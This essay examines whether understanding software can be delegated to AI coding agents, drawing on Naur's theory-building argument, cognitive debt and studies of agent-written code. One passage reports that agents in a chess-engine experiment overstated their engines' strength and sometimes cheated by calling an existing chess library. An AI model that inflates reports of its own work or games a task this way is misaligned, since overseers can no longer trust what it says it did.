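# Can understanding software be delegated to language models? Why programming languages may still matter when AI writes the code

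## What is the argument that understanding cannot be delegated?

Language models now write much of the software that people used to write themselves. Some programmers and computer scientists argue that people can delegate the typing and much of the thinking, but somebody still has to understand what the software should do and what it currently does. Many of them add that programming languages, the formal notations in which people have written software since the 1950s, are still the right place to record that understanding. Others expect these languages to disappear. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's prediction that "Code itself will go away in favor of just making the binary directly", where the binary is the raw instructions that a machine runs.

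Nobody knows how much of the world's new code comes from models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* also cites a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals guessed that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. The survey's measure is looser and self-reported.

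### Source code, models and agents

Source code is the text of a program in a form that people can read and edit. Programmers write it in a programming language, a notation with a fixed grammar and a defined effect for each valid statement. A processor cannot run that text directly, so a compiler, itself a program, translates it into machine code. (Some languages use an interpreter instead, which carries out the source as it goes.)

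A language model, by contrast, is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. If the prompt asks for a function that downloads a file, a likely continuation is the code of such a function. The model keeps nothing between prompts. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the surrounding software therefore has to resend the whole conversation every time.

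In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison settles on the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and a coding agent's tools include one that executes code. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides from August 2026, describes three layers in a coding agent. The model chooses the next step, a program called the harness checks that step against its rules and passes it on, and the operating system carries it out. The output of each command then becomes the model's next input.

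### How people change software today

Suppose customers of a small online shop pay when they order and can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse. An employee currently issues refunds by hand. The owner wants the shop's software to do this, so they type a prompt: "When a customer cancels an order, refund the payment."

The agent searches the shop's files for the code that handles cancellations, edits it, and adds a request to the payment company. It runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as expected, fixes any failures, and stops when it judges the task done. The owner gets back a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. A reviewer reads the diff and either sends it back or accepts it. If it is accepted, the shop releases the new version to its customers.

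UT Austin teaches students to make two decisions about a code change. Before the edits, a person decides whether it is the right change to make, and afterwards, whether it did what it was meant to do. In its slides, UT Austin warns that people skip the second decision because they liked the plan. The second decision is also the slow one. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that agents turned code review into a bottleneck.

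Martin Fowler, who wrote *Refactoring*, distinguishes vibe coding from agentic programming in *Agentic Programming* (2026). Vibe coders don't look at the code and forget that it exists, while people doing agentic programming care about the code, often review it in detail, and remain responsible for what it does and how it works. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025, and Willison wants to keep the term for unreviewed, prototype-quality code rather than apply it to everything a model produces. The argument about understanding has much less force against vibe coding, because if the shop is a weekend toy with no customers, nobody will maintain it or have to answer for it.

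### The argument in four steps

No single author has set out the whole argument. Put together from people who have defended parts of it, it goes like this:

1. Asking for a change requires knowing the system you want and the system you have.
2. Settling exactly how software behaves requires a notation with a fixed meaning.
3. Many people maintain a piece of software over many years, so they have to share what they know about it.
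4. Reviewing a change, and answering for it, takes someone who can tell what the code does.

So people must go on understanding software, and programming languages must remain the medium in which they do it.

The refund prompt is a fair test of step 1. It doesn't mention delivery charges, discount vouchers, or orders that are already half shipped. An agent will do something in each case, and the owner can object to its choice only if they have a view about what it should do. Michael Littman argues more generally in *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?* that accurately conveying what you want to a person, a programming language or a model takes training and practice. He grants that models now do part of the work of making a request understood.

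Knowing the system you have is the less obvious half of the step, as a payment bug in Karpathy's app MenuGen shows. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment company. The agent matched purchases to accounts by comparing email addresses. Many people use one address for Google and another for payments, so a customer could pay and receive nothing. The fix described in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) was to tie everything to a permanent user ID. Asking for that is easy once you know that the system holds two separate records of who somebody is. The refund feature could go wrong in the same way.

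But a claim made by people sympathetic to the argument creates a difficulty for step 1. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, start from Fred Brooks's claim that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the concepts, rather than writing them down. Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, adds that the first specification is "at best a hypothesis". If so, nobody knows what system they want before asking for it, and they find out by trying things. Step 1 then holds only in a weaker form, in which people must learn what they want at some point along the way, and an agent that produces quick drafts might well help them learn it faster.

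For step 2 it helps to look at some code. Here is one way to write the refund in the language Python:

```python
def cancel(order):
    if order.shipped:
        raise CannotCancel()
    refund(order.payment_id, order.amount_paid - order.amount_refunded)
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

If the order has shipped, the function does not cancel it. Otherwise it refunds what the customer paid, minus whatever the shop has already returned, and marks the order as cancelled. Without the subtraction, a customer who had already got £5 back for a missing item would get that £5 again. Both versions fit the English description "refund the payment", but they are different Python programs. A careful reader will also notice that the function does not prevent the same order from being cancelled twice, so avoiding a second refund depends on `refund` updating the record of what the shop has paid out.

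O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* says the notation provides a "repository of determinism", meaning the level at which people can find out exactly what the computer will do. That level has moved before. Programmers working in assembly language, a thin layer over machine code, had to look at the ones and zeros to be sure. With FORTRAN and C, the level moved up to the source code, and the compiler had to produce the right instructions. A sceptic can fairly ask why it should not move up again, to the prompt. The usual reply is that a compiler works from a language with a defined meaning, while a prompt like the owner's has several reasonable readings and the model picks one. This reply is convincing for loose prompts but weaker for a long, careful specification with many tests, and the O'Reilly article itself adds "at least, not yet".

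Modular, the company behind the programming language Mojo, states step 3 most clearly in a 2023 post that distinguishes three uses of code. In the human-to-computer use, a person tells a machine what to do. In the human-to-human use, people tell each other how the program behaves, which becomes necessary once a project is too big for one person to understand. In the computer-to-human use, which is new, a model generates source code and people read it to decide whether to accept it. Modular concludes that a language for the age of AI should above all be easy to read, and recommends Mojo. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is still sound, since most code, as the post observes, is written once and read many times.

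*Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs* (2025) gives a small example of what shared code adds to an answer. A model solved an arithmetic puzzle, reaching 37 by putting operators between given numbers, and supplied the program it had used for the search. The answer was correct, but the program never tried parentheses, which the rules allowed, so it missed some of the permitted expressions. A reader could not have learned this from the answer alone. Similarly, a developer who joins the shop in three years might read the code to find out which refunds the software was ever able to make. Joshi goes further in *What Is Code?* (2026) and treats code as a model of the business as well as a set of instructions.

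On step 4, Modular asks whether you would ship an app that processes online purchases without reading the source to check that it "does billing right". The expected answer is plainly no. In 2023 the reason was that models often made subtle mistakes, which is a somewhat weaker reason now that models have improved. UT Austin gives a reason that depends less on the quality of the model: "The agent can do the work; you own the result". Owning the result here means choosing the task, approving the plan, and inspecting both the diff and the evidence that it works.

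### People and languages are separate conclusions

The argument concludes both that people must understand software and that they need programming languages, but the first claim doesn't establish the second. Even if the shop's owner must understand how refunds work, the owner could learn this without reading Python, from a written policy, from test results, by cancelling orders on a practice copy of the shop, or by questioning the agent. The second claim follows only if these other routes lose something important, and only step 2 suggests what that might be.

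Programming languages could also remain useful after people stop reading code. Acher and Jézéquel had two coding agents build chess engines in 17 languages, from C and Rust to Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language, but only mainstream compiled languages reached the top band of playing strength. A typical first engine cost an estimated $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in the harder ones. The experiment covers one kind of program, and Acher and Jézéquel say they cannot separate the effect of a language from other factors, such as how well the models had learned it. Still, the results give agents a reason to use programming languages even if no person needs to understand the code. They also offer some support for step 4, since the agents overrated their own engines, usually by 200 to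 1,100 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, and in a few cases cheated by calling an existing chess library.

Mark Seemann, a programmer who has written a book on keeping code within human mental limits, argues in *Does code quality still matter* (2026) that questions about code quality have so far come down to questions about human cognition, because people wrote the code and had to edit it. The essay then imagines a future in which people do neither. In that future, the case for readable languages would have to rest on how they help AI agents.

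### Thinking and understanding

The claim about people has become a slogan, without the claim about languages. On 4 February 2026 an X user called kache wrote, "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". Karpathy repeated the line on 20 April at *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and credited it to a tweet. Ten days later Karpathy (2026) reposted the original, calling it a quote "I've been citing a lot recently". Many people still attribute the line to Karpathy. The idea is older, though. In *The Understanding Advantage*, AbuAlhaol (2026) recalls Tony Bailetti, a professor at Carleton University, saying nearly the same thing about business in 2014.

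Karpathy's reason for the line is the same as step 1, though he gave it in the first person. Information still has to get into a person's brain, because the person has to know what to build, why it is worth building and how to direct the agents.

The slogan depends on a difference between the work of thinking and the knowledge it produces. The essay *Understanding Bottleneck* describes thinking as labour, such as listing options or drafting code, and understanding as the model a person holds of why the work matters and whether it is correct. Justin Skycak argues in *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You’ve Already Thought* that the two are harder to separate, because understanding is the product of thinking. On this view, anyone who skips the thinking will not have the understanding, and only routine thinking that you have already done yourself is safe to hand over.

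Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Students understand proofs that they could never have found, and the shop's owner could come to understand the refund code by reading a good explanation of it. Following an explanation also takes thought, but much less than working the thing out. So the disagreement is about how much of the work a person can skip and still understand, and that can be tested. Joshi and Fowler agree with Skycak about design. In their conversation, Joshi says that reviewing a model's code is rarely enough, because the reviewer misses the thinking that happens while writing.

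People can have a model write software for them and end up not understanding it. *On learning programming in an age of LLMs* (Seemann, 2026) includes a letter from a reader with no formal training who had built a fairly large system with models and was trying to turn it into a product. Each fix led to another error. After months, the reader concluded that the system might be "above my own level of understanding", and noted that this gap was almost invisible as long as everything worked.

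### Three strengths of "cannot"

"You cannot delegate understanding" might mean that delegation is impossible in principle, however capable the agent. *Understanding Bottleneck* comes close to this when it states that "only a human can understand". On one reading this is trivially true, since nobody else can understand something for me, just as nobody else can exercise for me. The claim tells us something about software only if it means that software will go wrong unless a person understands it, and a single business that ran well for years on code that no person understood would refute that. Most of the people quoted here don't go so far. Karpathy said only that models "do not fully excel at understanding", which describes the models of 2026, and his interviewer, Stephanie Zhan, closed by wondering whether in a couple of years they would "take care of understanding as well".

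A more modest claim is that teams can delegate understanding, but that doing so causes problems. Teams that lose track of their software would be slow to repair it and would face bugs that nobody foresaw, as Seemann's correspondent did. Researchers would need to measure how serious these problems are and whether they shrink as agents improve. The claim could stop being true with the next generation of models.

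The last version of the argument is that delegation may work well and still leave nobody able to answer for the result. The shop's refunds might run smoothly for two years before a customer asks why the shop kept the delivery charge. The agent can give a reason, but if nobody at the shop can tell whether it is the real one, the owner can't vouch for it when passing it on. Better models don't obviously remove this problem, because it can arise even when the agent makes no mistakes. The argument does assume that somebody ought to be able to answer, and people will accept that more readily about customers' money than about the colour of a button.

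## What do programmers know that the code does not say, and what happens when a team loses it?

When a customer asks why the shop kept the delivery charge, the programmer who wrote that part of the software can probably answer best. Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, thought that this programmer knows things no document could contain. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers' main product is the knowledge in their own heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. People still quote the essay when they argue about AI-written code.

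### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, you have a theory of an activity if you can do it well and can also explain it, defend the way you do it, and answer questions about it. The activity can be as ordinary as planning where to put the furniture, which is one of Naur's examples.

Naur didn't think anyone could write such a theory down in full, because having one involves seeing that different situations are alike. To know Newton's mechanics you need more than the formula that force equals mass times acceleration. You also have to see that it covers both pendulums and planets, and spot the next thing it covers. Naur claimed that no set of criteria captures this kind of likeness, just as none captures what makes two faces or two tunes alike. (Software can now match faces and tunes, but it does so without criteria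 that a person could read and apply, so the comparison still works against documentation. Whether coding agents can have theories of their own is a separate matter.)

A program theory, in the same sense, is a programmer's knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. Naur thought it went beyond the documentation in three ways. The programmer can say what each part of the program stands for, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. They can justify each part, although the justification eventually depends on their own judgment. For example, if they cite a design rule to defend the ban on cancelling shipped orders, they still had to judge that the rule applied. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also find a way to make it that fits the existing design.

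Suppose the shop decides to send £5 to every customer whose order gets stuck in the warehouse. A programmer could write this in at least two ways:

```python
refund(order.payment_id, 5)          # use the shop's own function
payments.send(order.payment_id, 5)   # go straight to the payment company
```

Either line gets the customer their £5, and a test that checks for the £5 will pass. But if the customer later cancels, with the second line they get the £5 twice, because the shop's `cancel` function subtracts earlier refunds and only `refund` records them. A newcomer might write the second line, but a programmer who knows the shop's invariant, that all money goes back through `refund`, would not.

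Naur observed that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones belong in the program and which are patches stuck onto it. With enough patches, the program decays. A one-line comment could document this particular invariant, however.

### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur drew on two cases that he had either lived through or heard about from people involved. In one, a team had written a compiler that worked very well. A second team needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from the first team's work. Under a contract, they received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

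During the design phase, the second team sent their proposals to the original programmers for review. In several major cases, the second team had overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Instead, they proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity and power. The original programmers spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With that help, the second team got the compiler they wanted.

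Other programmers later took over the new compiler without any advice from the original team. About ten years later, a member of that team learned that the old structure was still visible but that "amorphous additions" had made it useless.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems the installers could easily solve.

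The compiler case doesn't show that the original programmers' knowledge was impossible to write down, because the facilities that the second team overlooked were in the documentation. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics suggests that the second team had the same information as the original programmers but didn't know which parts of it mattered. On this reading, the theory is spread across people, code and documents, and a team could pass on more of it by writing documents that direct newcomers to the parts that matter. This conclusion is much more hopeful than Naur's. Naur also complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, and the same complaint applies to these two stories.

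### Can a new team rebuild the theory?

Naur described a program as alive for as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, although it may go on running and producing useful results for years. People notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team would have to rebuild the theory. Naur thought that newcomers to a living program couldn't learn its theory by reading alone and had to work closely with people who already had it, much as someone learning an instrument needs a teacher.

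Naur then wrote, somewhat inconsistently, that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but a few lines later that revival is merely "at best costly" and may lead to a theory that differs from the original. He advised throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, calls Naur "dead wrong" about this in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*. Large companies revive abandoned systems all the time, because a few resignations at the wrong moment can leave a codebase with nobody who knows it. Goedecke has taken over such code himself. The method is to follow one path through the program from end to end, then branch out slowly, making careful changes along the way. Rewriting a large system from scratch doesn't work, because no team could reproduce its thousands of odd cases. Successful rewrites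 replace one isolated piece at a time, which still requires being able to change the old system.

The disagreement may be partly about program size. The compiler GCC grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to over 14 million in 2015. Goedecke finds it plausible that rewriting a program of the size Naur had in mind is fairly straightforward. In the biggest systems, everyone works with a theory that is partly wrong, so a competent engineer makes their best guess and deals with the consequences.

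Goedecke also treats an accurate theory as one good thing among many. Keeping one is harder when colleagues can edit your code or leave for other jobs, or when the law requires new features, but nobody concludes that companies should ban these things. Goedecke thinks language models involve a similar trade-off, because they make it harder to have a detailed theory but help people build a partial one quickly and make better use of it.

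The programmer Jani Hartikainen replied in August with CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). Hartikainen agrees that engineers can figure out unfamiliar codebases and that it's fine not to understand a large one fully, but argues that the mental model they end up with is a new one. Nobody can recover the thinking behind a program by reading its code, and Hartikainen believes this is all Naur meant by "impossible". Hartikainen also objects that Goedecke treats the theory as knowledge of source code only. Programmers also have to know about a program's accessibility rules, dependencies and even hasty shortcuts, so these are part of the theory and can't be traded off against it. Goedecke answered in a later edit that keeping the theory simple is still a coherent aim, and that adding complexity to please a customer means giving up some of that simplicity.

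The two hardly differ on the facts. Hartikainen saves Naur's claim by making it much weaker. A shop can change how its refunds work without its former programmers' original thoughts, as long as somebody has a theory of the program good enough to change the code without breaking it. Al Sweigart, who writes programming books, thinks people can acquire such a theory by reading. He writes in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2025) that working out a program from its source is difficult and messy but possible, and that documentation usually fails because companies neglect it.

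The original reasons still matter for some purposes. If a customer asks about the delivery charge, a new team can work out a sensible reason for keeping it, but it might not be the old team's reason. So losing a team probably hurts a company more when it has to justify its software than when it has to change it.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, provide some evidence about whether abandoned programs can be revived. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers it depends on to keep going, and it is often very low. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, studied 18 projects and found that 45% of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project after its key people left, which shows that some abandoned programs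 are revived. This doesn't quite refute Naur, since some of the 33 may have known the people they replaced, and a survey of successful revivals can't show how many attempts failed.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

A system that no single person understands can still be in good hands if the team together knows enough about it. Margaret-Anne Storey of the University of Victoria studies what happens when the team doesn't. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds of debt, meaning problems that a team lets build up and pays for later:

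- Technical debt is in the code. Somebody takes a shortcut that makes later changes harder, for instance by copying the refund calculation into three files, so that the next person has to find all three.
- Cognitive debt is in people. The team's shared understanding of the system wears away faster than they renew it. Everybody at the shop might assume that a colleague knows how refunds and vouchers interact, when nobody does.
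- Intent debt is in documents that are missing or out of date. Suppose the shop keeps the delivery charge because its courier bills for every booking, and nobody writes this down. A year later, an agent tidying up the refund code removes the rule.

Storey saw the difference while teaching an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built products. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking things elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written down their reasons. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it concerns one team of students in a hurry, and Storey allows that their code might have been messy too.

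Storey expects AI to shift the balance between these debts. Agents can clean up code and write tests, so technical debt may shrink. But Storey, like Joshi, worries that people who accept generated code miss the understanding that comes from writing it, even badly. Storey's concern is "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for accepting AI output with hardly any scrutiny, and not the handing of a defined task to a tool such as a spell-checker. Shaw and Nave found that surrender makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong, which would help explain why a team might not notice what it has lost.

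Storey's warning signs of cognitive debt include reluctance to change the system, changes with surprising results, newcomers who take a long time to get up to speed, and dependence on one or two experts. Teams that simply have bad code show most of these signs too, so the signs aren't enough to diagnose it. Most of Storey's remedies are familiar, such as code review, pair programming and recording the reasons for decisions at the time. A less obvious one is to have an agent build a feature again in a different way, which now takes little effort, and use the exercise to rebuild the team's understanding of it.

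Some researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in individuals' engagement and skills, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts this use with Storey's.

### Conversations that nobody needs to have any more

In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) offers an explanation for why a team's understanding might wear away faster with agents, even if nobody is lazy and the code is good. He points out that changing a colleague's code used to be a nuisance. To change their storage layer, the part that saves and retrieves data, you usually had to read their code and ask them questions. You might also have to talk to another team whose service depended on it. These conversations kept people's understanding of the system consistent with each other's. Sometimes Ronacher and a colleague had to work out again why the system was built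 the way it was before they could change it.

With agents, one developer can add a new way to log in, another can add caching, and a third can rebuild the database and make the interface pink. Each change may be reasonable, but none of the three has to talk to the others or get to know the code they are changing. In the story of Babel, work stops when the builders lose their common language. In software, Ronacher writes, "The tower does not fall, it just keeps rising," so the team gets no signal that anything is wrong until much later.

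Some developers who use AI seem to talk to each other less. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of research, describes a field study which observed that heavy users may come to prefer a chatbot to a colleague. The review also reports that developers are using help channels less, partly because they don't want colleagues to see the gaps in their knowledge. Panellists in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) reported spending less time communicating with others, which the paper connects with AI that explains code and finds the people who wrote it.

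Other studies found no change, or a change in the other direction. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than three quarters of developers reported no change in how often they had meetings, how long they spent in them, or how much email they wrote, and this varied little with how often they used AI. But Ronacher is concerned less about meetings and email than about conversations over a particular piece of code. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) links discerning use of AI to more interaction between colleagues, which it links in turn to fewer signs of social trouble in the team. A minority of the developers reported the opposite, with AI replacing colleagues.

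*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined 1,356 open-source projects. After adopting AI, the projects generally gained contributors and relied less on a few of them, although communication stayed concentrated. This is somewhat reassuring about truck factors, but AI use was most common in small projects with little collaboration, where there were fewer conversations to lose. None of these studies measured whether a team's shared understanding had declined, so Ronacher's mechanism remains a plausible guess about some teams.

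### What practitioners report

Programmers have written a great deal about losing track of their own software. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources on this, most of them from outside academic journals. They searched between May and September 2026, started with 135 candidates, and excluded those that were irrelevant or scored below 5 out of 10 for quality. Practitioners wrote 58 of the 76 sources and companies or vendors wrote 11. The rest were five preprints, an industry report and a technical document. The sources date from February 2025 to September 2026.

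Many of the accounts describe code that works, passes its tests and ships, even though the people who merged it can't explain it. Nobody notices the problem until someone has to change the code or deal with an incident. One practitioner compares "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, a few people who end up with all the deep knowledge, and newcomers whose colleagues can't tell them why the code is the way it is. Some write about feeling anxious, or feeling like a factory manager instead of a craftsman.

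The practitioners blame cognitive debt on several things. Agents produce code faster than people can take it in, and polished code makes readers less wary. Reviews become shallower as the volume grows, and people under deadline pressure accept whatever works. When an AI session ends, its reasoning is lost unless somebody saves it. A few practitioners deny that AI is the real cause and see cognitive debt as an old bad habit that AI makes worse.

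They also propose many remedies. Some teams use what Tavantzis and colleagues call comprehension gates, which require developers to show that they understand a change before merging it. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until they can explain it. Another suggestion is to generate no more code than you can review in one sitting. One source recommends that two developers retype a complicated generated algorithm together and discuss it as they go. To find existing debt, a team can pick files that change often and check whether two engineers can each explain them.

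The review doesn't show how common these problems are. Its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it was unlikely to include developers who understand their generated code well. Tavantzis and colleagues wanted to describe the accounts, and they deliberately give no frequencies. The sources also aren't fully independent of each other. Many of them respond to a blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, although the team left out pieces that only restated her position. The accounts are more useful as a list of things to test, and few of the remedies have been properly tested.

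### Is generated code harder to maintain?

If AI-assisted code leaves people with less understanding, whoever maintains it later should have more trouble. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a recipe web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

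The new developers did about equally well with both kinds of code. Those who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173, but individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. On an automated 1-to-10 score of code quality made by CodeScene, where Borg works, the developers extending AI-assisted code scored 8.49 and the others 8.44. The developers' ratings of their own productivity were also close, at 3.95 and 4.06 out of 5. Of the developers extending AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method more complicated, compared with 31% of the others, but they also simplified such methods more often.

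This is a real null result, but not a very precise one. Borg and colleagues aimed for 256 completed tasks. With 75 people in the second phase, they could reliably detect only large differences and had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent.

The experiment also tests something slightly different from Naur's claim. Every developer in the second phase was new to the code, like the second team in the compiler case, and none could rely on the people who wrote it for advice. They could still extend a small program in a few hours, whether or not it had been written with AI, and the result suggests that AI-assisted code is about as easy for a newcomer to extend as other code. It can't show whether the people who used AI understood their own work less well, or what a company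 would lose if it had to rely on them later.

Studies of repositories, which hold a project's code and its history, cover real agents over longer periods. Agents and people propose changes as pull requests, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests made by five agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. Relative to its size, no agent's code needed more follow-up work than human code, and three agents' code needed less. Developers reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The reversal rates for the other three agents were not reliably different from the human rate.

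Kraishan concludes that the "feared debt has not materialized", at least on these measures and in this period. The projects were popular and public, and people may have given the agents small, well-defined tasks. Ninety days may also be too short for a team to forget why it did something.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects for about a year and looked at the purpose of each later change. Overall, developers and agents changed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones (the estimate was 11% higher, with a plausible range from 15% lower to 45% higher). But they corrected agent-written lines, mainly to fix bugs, at a 49% higher rate. The absolute gap was modest, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days of merging.

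Xia and Miller also compared projects and found that agent code needed more maintenance relative to human code where more pull requests were merged without review, about 6% more for each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Review is one of the few occasions when a second person learns what the code does, so lost understanding could explain this result, but careless teams may also skip reviews and do other things badly. Within projects, when the share of agent code rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a change in the following month was a correction rose by about 8%. Changes made by people showed the same pattern.

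*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of code from the same 215 projects, and shows that the results depend quite a lot on how researchers measure survival. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code before anybody changed it, under nearly all the choices of method. Devin works with less supervision, and its code seemed to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses, but in only 3 of 22 after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

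The higher rate of corrections is also in doubt. Measuring it requires sorting thousands of changes into bug fixes and other work, which simple keyword rules do badly. When Rahman and colleagues sorted changes with language models and adjusted for the models' mistakes, about a quarter of changes to both agent code and human code were corrections. They also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result depended on the sorting method. These findings leave the 49% unsettled, but they don't refute Xia and Miller, whose sorting agreed very closely with a person's on a sample of 100 changes.

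Counting changes is an indirect way to study understanding. Lines may stay the same for months because they work, or because nobody dares change them. Storey lists reluctance to change a system as a symptom of cognitive debt, so a team with severe cognitive debt could look healthy in these statistics.

The studies also disagree about how much of the maintenance people do, though both found that people do most of it. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later changes to agent code. In Xia and Miller's projects, agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. The first dataset ends in December 2025 and the second in May 2026, so the agents' share may have changed in between.

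## How much must you know before you can ask for the right change?

Whether people or agents maintain the shop's software, somebody has to tell them what to change. The owner's prompt was "When a customer cancels an order, refund the payment." This sounds complete enough that a new employee would probably get started, but they would soon come back with questions, some of which the owner may never have thought about.

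### What the refund request leaves open

Some of the questions are about what the shop wants, and others are about what its software does now. The table lists a few of them. "Convention" means what nearly any programmer or accountant would do without asking.

| Decision | What settles it | Facts the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cancellation trigger a refund? | The prompt | None |
| The customer already got £5 back. Do they now get the full price? | Existing code, if the agent finds it | `refund` records earlier refunds |
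| One of two parcels has left. Can the customer still cancel? | Existing code, in part | Whether `order.shipped` becomes true with the first parcel or the last |
| The customer clicks "cancel" twice. Does the shop pay twice? | Convention (no) | Whether the payment company ignores a repeated request |
| Does the refund include sales tax? | Convention and tax law | Whether `amount_paid` includes tax |
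| The customer used a £10 voucher. Do they get it back? | A guess | Whether `amount_paid` counts vouchers as money |
| Does the shop keep the delivery charge? | A guess | The courier bills for every booking, which nobody wrote down |

Refunding a voucher purchase correctly requires knowing both the shop's voucher policy and what the code records as paid. Suppose a customer buys a £50 lamp with a £10 voucher and pays £40 by card. If the checkout code counts vouchers as money, `amount_paid` holds 50, and refunding that amount gives the customer £10 in cash for the voucher. An agent that knows the policy perfectly will still get this wrong unless it checks what the field contains.

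Existing code is also weaker evidence than it looks. For example, one parcel may block the whole order only because nobody considered orders with two parcels. But if somebody writes the courier's terms into the project, the agent can look them up instead of guessing.

### Twenty decisions and one mistake

Suppose the full list had 20 yes-or-no decisions. The software could then behave in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different ways, all compatible with the owner's sentence. If an agent gets each decision right with probability 0.95, it gets all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 0.99 per decision, that rises to 82%.

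Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent, so that getting the voucher right tells you nothing about whether the agent also got the tax right. Real decisions are often related, because an agent that checks what `amount_paid` holds will probably get both right, and one that doesn't may get both wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, more attempts come out entirely right than the multiplication predicts, and the failed attempts contain more mistakes on average. If you assume nothing about how the decisions relate, an agent with a 0.95 chance of getting each decision right could get all twenty right anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. At 0.99 it gets all twenty right at least 80% of the time, because the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed twenty times 1%.

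*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models build software for 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, with about five separately tested requirements per job. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 88.5% of the requirements. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got about 54% of the jobs entirely right, but it got 67% (plausible range 58% to 76%). Its mistakes therefore tended to fall in the same jobs, so the multiplication underestimates how often a model gets a whole job right.

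Twenty decisions, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, produce one wrong decision on average, whether or not they are independent. If the agent is that good, the owner has to find the wrong answer rather than dictate all 20, so they need to know enough to recognise it.

### Can you say exactly what you want?

Dijkstra (1979), a Dutch computer scientist, thought that ordinary language would make such mistakes harder to find. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* is a reply to people who hoped to instruct computers in their native language. They found formal notation burdensome and expected programming to get easier if the machine did more of the work. Dijkstra answered that the choice of interface also affects the total amount of work, because both sides have to communicate across it. A bad interface can leave both the person and the machine with more to do.

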